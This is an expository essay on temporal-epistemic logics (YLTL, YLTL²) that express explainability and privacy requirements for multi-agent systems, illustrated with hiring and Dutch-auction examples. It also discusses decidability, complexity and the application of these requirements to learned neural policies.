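Suppose agent 1 in the alarm team observes only its own signal and the alarm. When it signals and the alarm sounds, the state could be (1,1,0), (1,0,1) or (1,1,1). Its signal made a difference only in (1,1,0), so agent 1 can't tell whether it did. If the designers let agent 1 see agent 3's signal too, it can always tell, because in these states its signal made a difference exactly when agent 3 was silent. Whether agent 1 can tell depends only on what it observes in each possible state, so this is a property of the system and doesn't require anyone to write an explanation.

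*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) expresses such properties in a logic called YLTL ("whY Linear-time Temporal Logic"), which combines statements about time, knowledge and what might have happened.

### Time, knowledge and alternatives

A *run* of a system is an infinite sequence of time points, each with a list of the facts that hold then. The temporal operators describe a single run. □φ means φ holds now and at every later point, and ◇ again means "eventually". Other operators refer to the next step or to the past.

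The formula K_a φ, where K_a is the knowledge operator, means "agent a knows φ". It is true if φ holds in every run that agent a can't distinguish from the actual one by its observations so far. For example, if agent 1 is silent and hears the alarm, it knows that agent 3 signalled, because agent 3 signals in every state that fits these observations.

The counterfactual operator φ ◇→_a ψ means "if φ had held, ψ might have held". It is true if, among the runs where φ holds at this point, ψ holds in at least one of those closest to the actual run. A *similarity relation* defines closeness, and the subscript a shows whose relation is used, since each agent can have its own. In the paper's examples, one run is at least as close to the actual run as another if every change it makes to the agents' choices also occurs in the other.

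This analysis goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who assumed that any two alternatives are comparable, but changes by different agents often aren't. When the alarm is silent in (1,0,0), a signal from agent 2 or one from agent 3 would have set it off, and neither change contains the other. Lewis's rule for "would" then makes two incompatible statements true: "if the alarm had sounded, agent 2 would have signalled" and "if the alarm had sounded, agent 2 would have stayed silent." Finkbeiner and Siber add a stricter "would" that has to hold for every such alternative, which makes both statements false.

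Their central requirement concerns an applicant, agent a, who wants a job offer:

□( ¬offer → ⋁ K_a( (α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer ) )

Here ¬ means "not", and ⋁ means "for at least one pair of the applicant's attribute values, α and β". The formula requires that whenever the applicant has no offer, the applicant knows, for at least one specific pair of attribute values, that applying with them might have brought one. A system meets the requirement if the formula holds in all its runs. Finkbeiner and Siber call this Internal Counterfactual Explainability because the changes involve only the applicant's own choices.

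### Two hiring systems with the same outcomes

In each round of their example, the recruiter chooses a preferred field (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. At the same time, the applicant chooses a field and gender to apply with, so the "applicant" represents a series of different people. The recruiter makes an offer if both attributes match.

In the explainable version, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference after applying. In the unexplainable version, the applicant sees only the application and whether there is an offer. Both versions have the same possible runs, and the applicant cannot guarantee ever getting an offer in either.

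Suppose a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the explainable version, she learns that applying for sales would have brought an offer. In the unexplainable version, the rejection fits five different preferences, and no application would have succeeded under more than one of them. She therefore can't name any application that she knows would have worked. (The starting state has to be exempt from the requirement, because nobody has applied yet and no change could bring an offer at that point.)

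Finkbeiner and Siber define three variants of the requirement.

| Requirement | What somebody must know when there is no offer |
|---|---|
| Internal | The applicant knows a particular change to their own choices that might have brought an offer |
| Weak | The applicant knows that some change to their own choices might have, but perhaps not which |
| General | The applicant knows a particular change to their own or the recruiter's choices that might have |
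| External | The recruiter knows a particular change to the applicant's choices that might have |

The weak requirement differs from the internal one only in the order of two operators:

K_a( ⋁ ( (α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer ) )

The unexplainable version meets this requirement, because whatever the recruiter wanted, some application would have matched. (The published formula puts the "or" inside the condition, which is then always true, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.)

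A system that meets the internal requirement also meets the weak and the general ones, but the converse is false. Suppose the applicant can't qualify for accounting. If the recruiter wants an accountant, no application could have led to an offer, so the internal requirement fails even when the applicant sees the recruiter's preference. The general requirement still holds, because the applicant knows that a different preference might have led to an offer.

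Whether these requirements hold depends heavily on the similarity relation, as the external requirement shows. An applicant may not regard having a different gender as a real alternative, so their relation can exclude runs in which their gender changes. With that exclusion, if a woman applies and the recruiter wants a man, the internal requirement fails for her. The external requirement can still hold because the recruiter's relation allows gender to change, even though both agents see exactly the same facts. Excluding changes of gender also keeps possible discrimination out of the internal explanation. The general requirement can bring it back, since the applicant knows that a recruiter who hadn't wanted a man might have made her an offer.

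### Knowing the whole cause

The hiring formula lists every pair of attribute values in advance. That doesn't work if a decision depends on what an agent did over an unlimited number of steps. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, therefore extend the logic so that a formula can refer to the cause without listing the candidates:

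□( ψ → ∃X. K_a( X ⇝_A ψ ) )

The formula means that whenever the outcome ψ occurs, there is some X that agent a knows to be the cause of ψ when only the actions in the set A can change. The extended logic is called YLTL² because it quantifies over sets of runs.

X is a *temporal cause*, a variant of actual causation for processes that unfold over time. It is a property of whole sequences of actions. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) explains that marking the responsible events on a run is not enough, because the marks don't show whether two events were each responsible on its own or only together, or whether a repeated event mattered once or every time.

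Formally, let π be the actual run. A sequence of actions belongs to the cause of ψ if ψ still holds in every run that

- has the same actions as π outside A, and
- changes an action in A only where the sequence changes it too.

The smallest changes that lead out of this set are the smallest ones that could have prevented the outcome.

The choice of A gives three requirements. Internal Causal Explainability (ICE) uses the agent's own actions, External Causal Explainability (ECE) uses everyone else's, and Full Causal Explainability (FCE) uses all of them. The hiring paper also uses ICE and ECE, but there the C stands for "counterfactual", and ECE is about what the recruiter knows. From here on, the abbreviations have the auction paper's meaning.

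### A signal that explains a lost auction

In a Dutch auction, the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it at each step, and the first to bid wins. If several bidders bid first at the same step, one of them wins at random. Suppose bidder 2 bids at step 2, bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 3, and bidder 2 wins.

If only bidder 1's actions can change, the cause of bidder 1's loss is that it bid at neither step 1 nor step 2. A bid at step 1 would have won, and a bid at step 2 would have tied with bidder 2 and might have won.

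In the *blind* version of the auction, bidder 1 sees only their own bids, their own result and whether the auction is open. Bidder 1 therefore cannot rule out that bidder 2 bid at step 1. In that case a bid at step 2 would have been too late, and the cause would be only that bidder 1 didn't bid at step 1. The two possible runs have different causes, so bidder 1 doesn't know the cause and ICE fails.

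In the *public* version, everyone sees all the bids, so bidder 1 knows the cause but also learns what everyone else did. In the *explained* version, all bidders receive a signal when the first bid arrives, but the signal doesn't reveal who made the bid. Bidder 1 receives the signal at step 2 and knows that a bid at step 1 or 2 could have won.

Finkbeiner and colleagues express the privacy requirement in the same logic:

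□ ¬K_1( b₂ )

Bidder 1 never knows that bidder 2 is bidding at the current step. The table shows which requirements hold for three bidders.

| Version | ICE | ECE | FCE | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | no | no | no | yes |
| Public | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explained | yes | no | no | yes |

The explained version fails ECE because bidder 1 can't tell whose bids would have had to disappear. With only two bidders, it also fails the privacy requirement, because if bidder 1 hears the signal without having bid, the bid must have come from bidder 2.

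*Runtime Verification* (2026) defines *opacity*, a standard secrecy property, by nearly the same formula, and points out that it hides only that something happened. In the explained auction, until the signal comes, bidder 1 knows that nobody has bid, including bidder 2. If bidder 2 also wanted to hide that they had not yet bid, they would need a second requirement.

ICE requires an agent to know more than the hiring paper does. Even in the blind auction, bidder 1 knows that bidding at step 1 might have won. The hiring paper requires knowing only one such change, so the blind auction would be explainable by its standard. ICE requires knowing the exact cause, which includes the last step at which a bid could still have won. Knowing that step is useful because bids get cheaper as the auction goes on.

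Ties show a limit of this kind of cause. If bidders 1 and 2 tie for first and bidder 2 wins by chance, bidder 1 could have won without changing anything. The set X is then empty, and bidder 1 can know this. Finkbeiner and colleagues interpret the empty set to mean that bidder 1's actions were already optimal. But if the tie occurred at step 2, a bid at step 1 would have made the win certain. The logic distinguishes only between possible and impossible outcomes, so a better chance of winning doesn't count as an improvement.

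### How the requirements relate

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that FCE implies both ICE and ECE. An agent who knows the full cause can work out the cause in terms of some agents' actions, because that cause is the part of the full cause in which all other actions stay as they were.

Neither ICE nor ECE implies the other. The explained auction meets only ICE, and a variant of Rock Paper Scissors meets only ECE. In the ordinary game, a player who sees only the result can work out what the opponent chose, so all three requirements hold. The variant adds a fourth choice, Well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then doesn't know whether the opponent chose paper, which scissors would have beaten, or Well, which paper would have beaten. ICE therefore fails, but ECE holds because the player still knows which choices by the opponent would have changed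 the result. The uncertainty also protects the opponent, since a player who loses with scissors knows in the ordinary game that the opponent chose rock, but in the variant the opponent could have chosen Well.

A second theorem is that in a deterministic system, if an outcome has occurred and an agent knows its cause, the agent also knows that the outcome has occurred. This can fail if chance plays a role, because an agent may know that chance could have produced the outcome without knowing whether it did. Designers can restore the theorem by modelling chance as another agent whose coin flips decide such cases. Explanations can then refer to the coin flips too.

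Explainability and privacy are sometimes incompatible. Finkbeiner and colleagues also modelled a cooperative game in which each player chooses heads or tails, and everyone wins if all the coins match. Each player sees only their own coin and the result. With more than two players, ICE holds if a signal tells a player when their coin was the only mismatch. But that player then knows what every other coin showed, which violates the requirement that player 2's coin stay hidden from player 1 after a loss. No other signal would avoid this, because a player who knows that turning their own coin would have won also knows that all the others matched. In the auction, by contrast, bidder 1 needs to know only when the first bid came, and with three or more bidders that doesn't reveal who made it.

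### What a computer can check

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that an algorithm can decide whether a given finite system satisfies a given YLTL formula. The proof translates the formula into a first-order logic that can compare different runs at the same time point. They don't report an implementation.

The extended logic is harder to check because X stands for a set of runs, and related logics that allow arbitrary statements about such sets are undecidable. Finkbeiner and colleagues can avoid this problem because every outcome in a given run has exactly one cause. To decide whether an agent knows the cause, the algorithm only has to check whether the cause is the same in all the runs the agent can't distinguish. It checks one sequence of actions at a time, and each sequence must belong to the cause in all of these runs or in none of them.

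The first version of the paper claimed that this method works for every formula, but a correction limits it to a fragment of the logic. In this fragment, the part of a formula governed by "there is some X" may use "and", "knows" and "at every point", for example, but not "or". The outcome must be an ordinary temporal formula that doesn't refer to knowledge or further causes.

The correction gives an example in which the method fails. Suppose events a and b both happen, and a formula states that some X is the cause of "a or b" and is also either the cause of a or the cause of b. No such X exists, but the method accepts the formula because it can use the cause of a for some sequences and the cause of b for others. ICE, ECE, FCE and the privacy requirements belong to the fragment for which the method is correct.

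Both logics have *non-elementary* complexity, which means that the computation needed can grow as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height depends on how deeply the formula nests its operators. ICE, ECE and FCE have little nesting, so the computation needed to check them grows exponentially with the size of the formula for the outcome, but only polynomially with the size of the system.

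A prototype ran on an ordinary Apple computer with 36 GB of memory. The table shows the times for the explained auction.

| Bidders | ICE | ECE | FCE | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 1.4 s | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |
| 4 | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 4.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 5 | 8.0 s | 9.9 s | 10.4 s | 0.3 s |

The system itself grows exponentially with the number of agents. The largest coin game had only 12 players and 4,096 transitions.

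Explaining a single run can take less computation than verifying what agents will know in all runs. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) extend sufficient reasons to systems that run indefinitely. In their example, an arbiter never gives user 2 access to a resource once user 1 has asked for it. If both users ask at every step, user 1's first request is a minimal sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access. They prove that checking such a reason is PSPACE-complete, which is hard in the worst case but takes far less time than a tower of exponentials.

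They also show that there is always a single most general reason if reasons can be temporal properties. For example, the most general reason that user 1 eventually gets access is that user 1 asks at some point. Since this reason is unique, as temporal causes are, one might be able to check in a similar way whether an agent will always know it.

### What the logic assumes about agents and models

These logics assume an ideal agent that remembers everything it has observed, keeps track of the number of steps, knows the model of the system and draws every conclusion that follows. To understand a loss in the explained auction, a bidder has to remember when the signal came and combine it with the rule for ties. Some people won't manage this, and the guarantee covers only whether they had the information they needed. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which lists requirements for self-explaining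 systems in ordinary prose, also requires the system to have a dedicated means of producing the information, which the logic leaves out.

The model also has to be accurate. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) notes that models of large systems may be unavailable, inaccurate or too costly to build. Suppose the real auction in the example sends its signal one step late. Bidder 1 would hear it at step 3, at the same time as bidding, and wrongly conclude that the bid had tied for first place and lost by chance, when bidder 2 had already won. The proof that bidders always know the cause would hold for the model but not for the real auction.

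One can include doubts about the model in the model itself. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines explanation relative to what an agent knows, and a hidden variable can represent the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct. For the auction, the designers could combine the prompt signal and the late signal in one system, with a hidden choice at the start determining which applies. Bidder 1 could not then tell a tie from a late signal, and the model checker would correctly report that ICE fails.

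The auction paper also keeps the other agents' actions fixed when it changes one agent's action. It can therefore conclude that a choice could have prevented the outcome even if another agent would have countered that choice, as the assassin would have countered the bodyguard's. A different similarity relation could let the other agents react, but someone would have to specify how they would react.

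### Applying the requirements to learned policies

None of these examples involves a trained network. One can verify a requirement such as ICE for a trained team only if the model contains the agents' policies or at least every action they might take.

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify temporal properties of teams of neural networks that have memory and observe only part of their environment. They assume that piecewise-linear formulas describe the networks and the environment, which makes properties with a fixed time limit decidable. Properties without a time limit, such as a condition holding at every point in time, are undecidable in general, although their methods can prove some of them.

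Their formulas describe one run at a time, so they can't express what an agent knows or what might have happened otherwise. With a fixed time limit, a requirement like the hiring one would become a linear arithmetic statement that alternates between "for every run" and "there is a run". Such statements are decidable in principle, but the alternation makes them much harder to check. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) reports that even ordinary safety certificates are getting harder to provide as policies grow.

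A smaller model could reduce the computation needed, but its errors affect knowledge and alternatives differently. Suppose a model of the unexplainable hiring system comes from recordings in which the recruiter always wanted a woman for IT or a woman for sales. In this model, a woman rejected for IT knows that she would have received an offer if she had applied for sales. The real recruiter sometimes wants an accountant, so the applicant doesn't know this. An abstraction that leaves out possible runs therefore makes agents appear to know more than they do.

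Adding impossible runs to the model is safer when proving that an agent knows something, because the agent then has more possibilities to rule out. But a "might have" statement could then be true in the model only because an impossible run contains the required offer. A proof therefore needs either an exact model or separate abstractions for knowledge and "might have". An exact model is most realistic when short rules replace the networks and the environment is small and finite.

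Memory needs a new definition too, because a network with limited memory doesn't retain everything it has observed. One could define its knowledge as whatever holds in all runs that lead to the same internal state. However, internal states consist of real numbers, and almost any difference between two histories will change some of them slightly. By this definition, the network would know nearly everything it had observed, even if the differences in its internal state were too small to affect its actions.

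Training can also aim for such properties directly. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains teams to satisfy *hyperproperties*, properties that compare several runs. In one example, every path a firefighter might take must have a matching path for a medic, who stays within range and never enters a zone before the fire there is out. The method expresses the requirement as a formula in the logic HyperLTL and rewards the team according to how close it came to satisfying the formula. This raises the probability of satisfying the formula but doesn't prove that the team always will. HyperLTL also can't express every statement about knowledge, so a requirement like ICE might need a more expressive logic.

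For networks that are too large to verify, developers could instead measure how often an agent's observations are enough to identify the cause of an outcome. They could use a simulator to find the cause in many runs, then train a predictor to infer it from the agent's observations alone. If the predictor were right in 95% of a large sample of new runs, the observations would usually be enough. Knowledge in the logical sense is stronger, because it requires the same answer to be right in every run where the agent would observe the same things.
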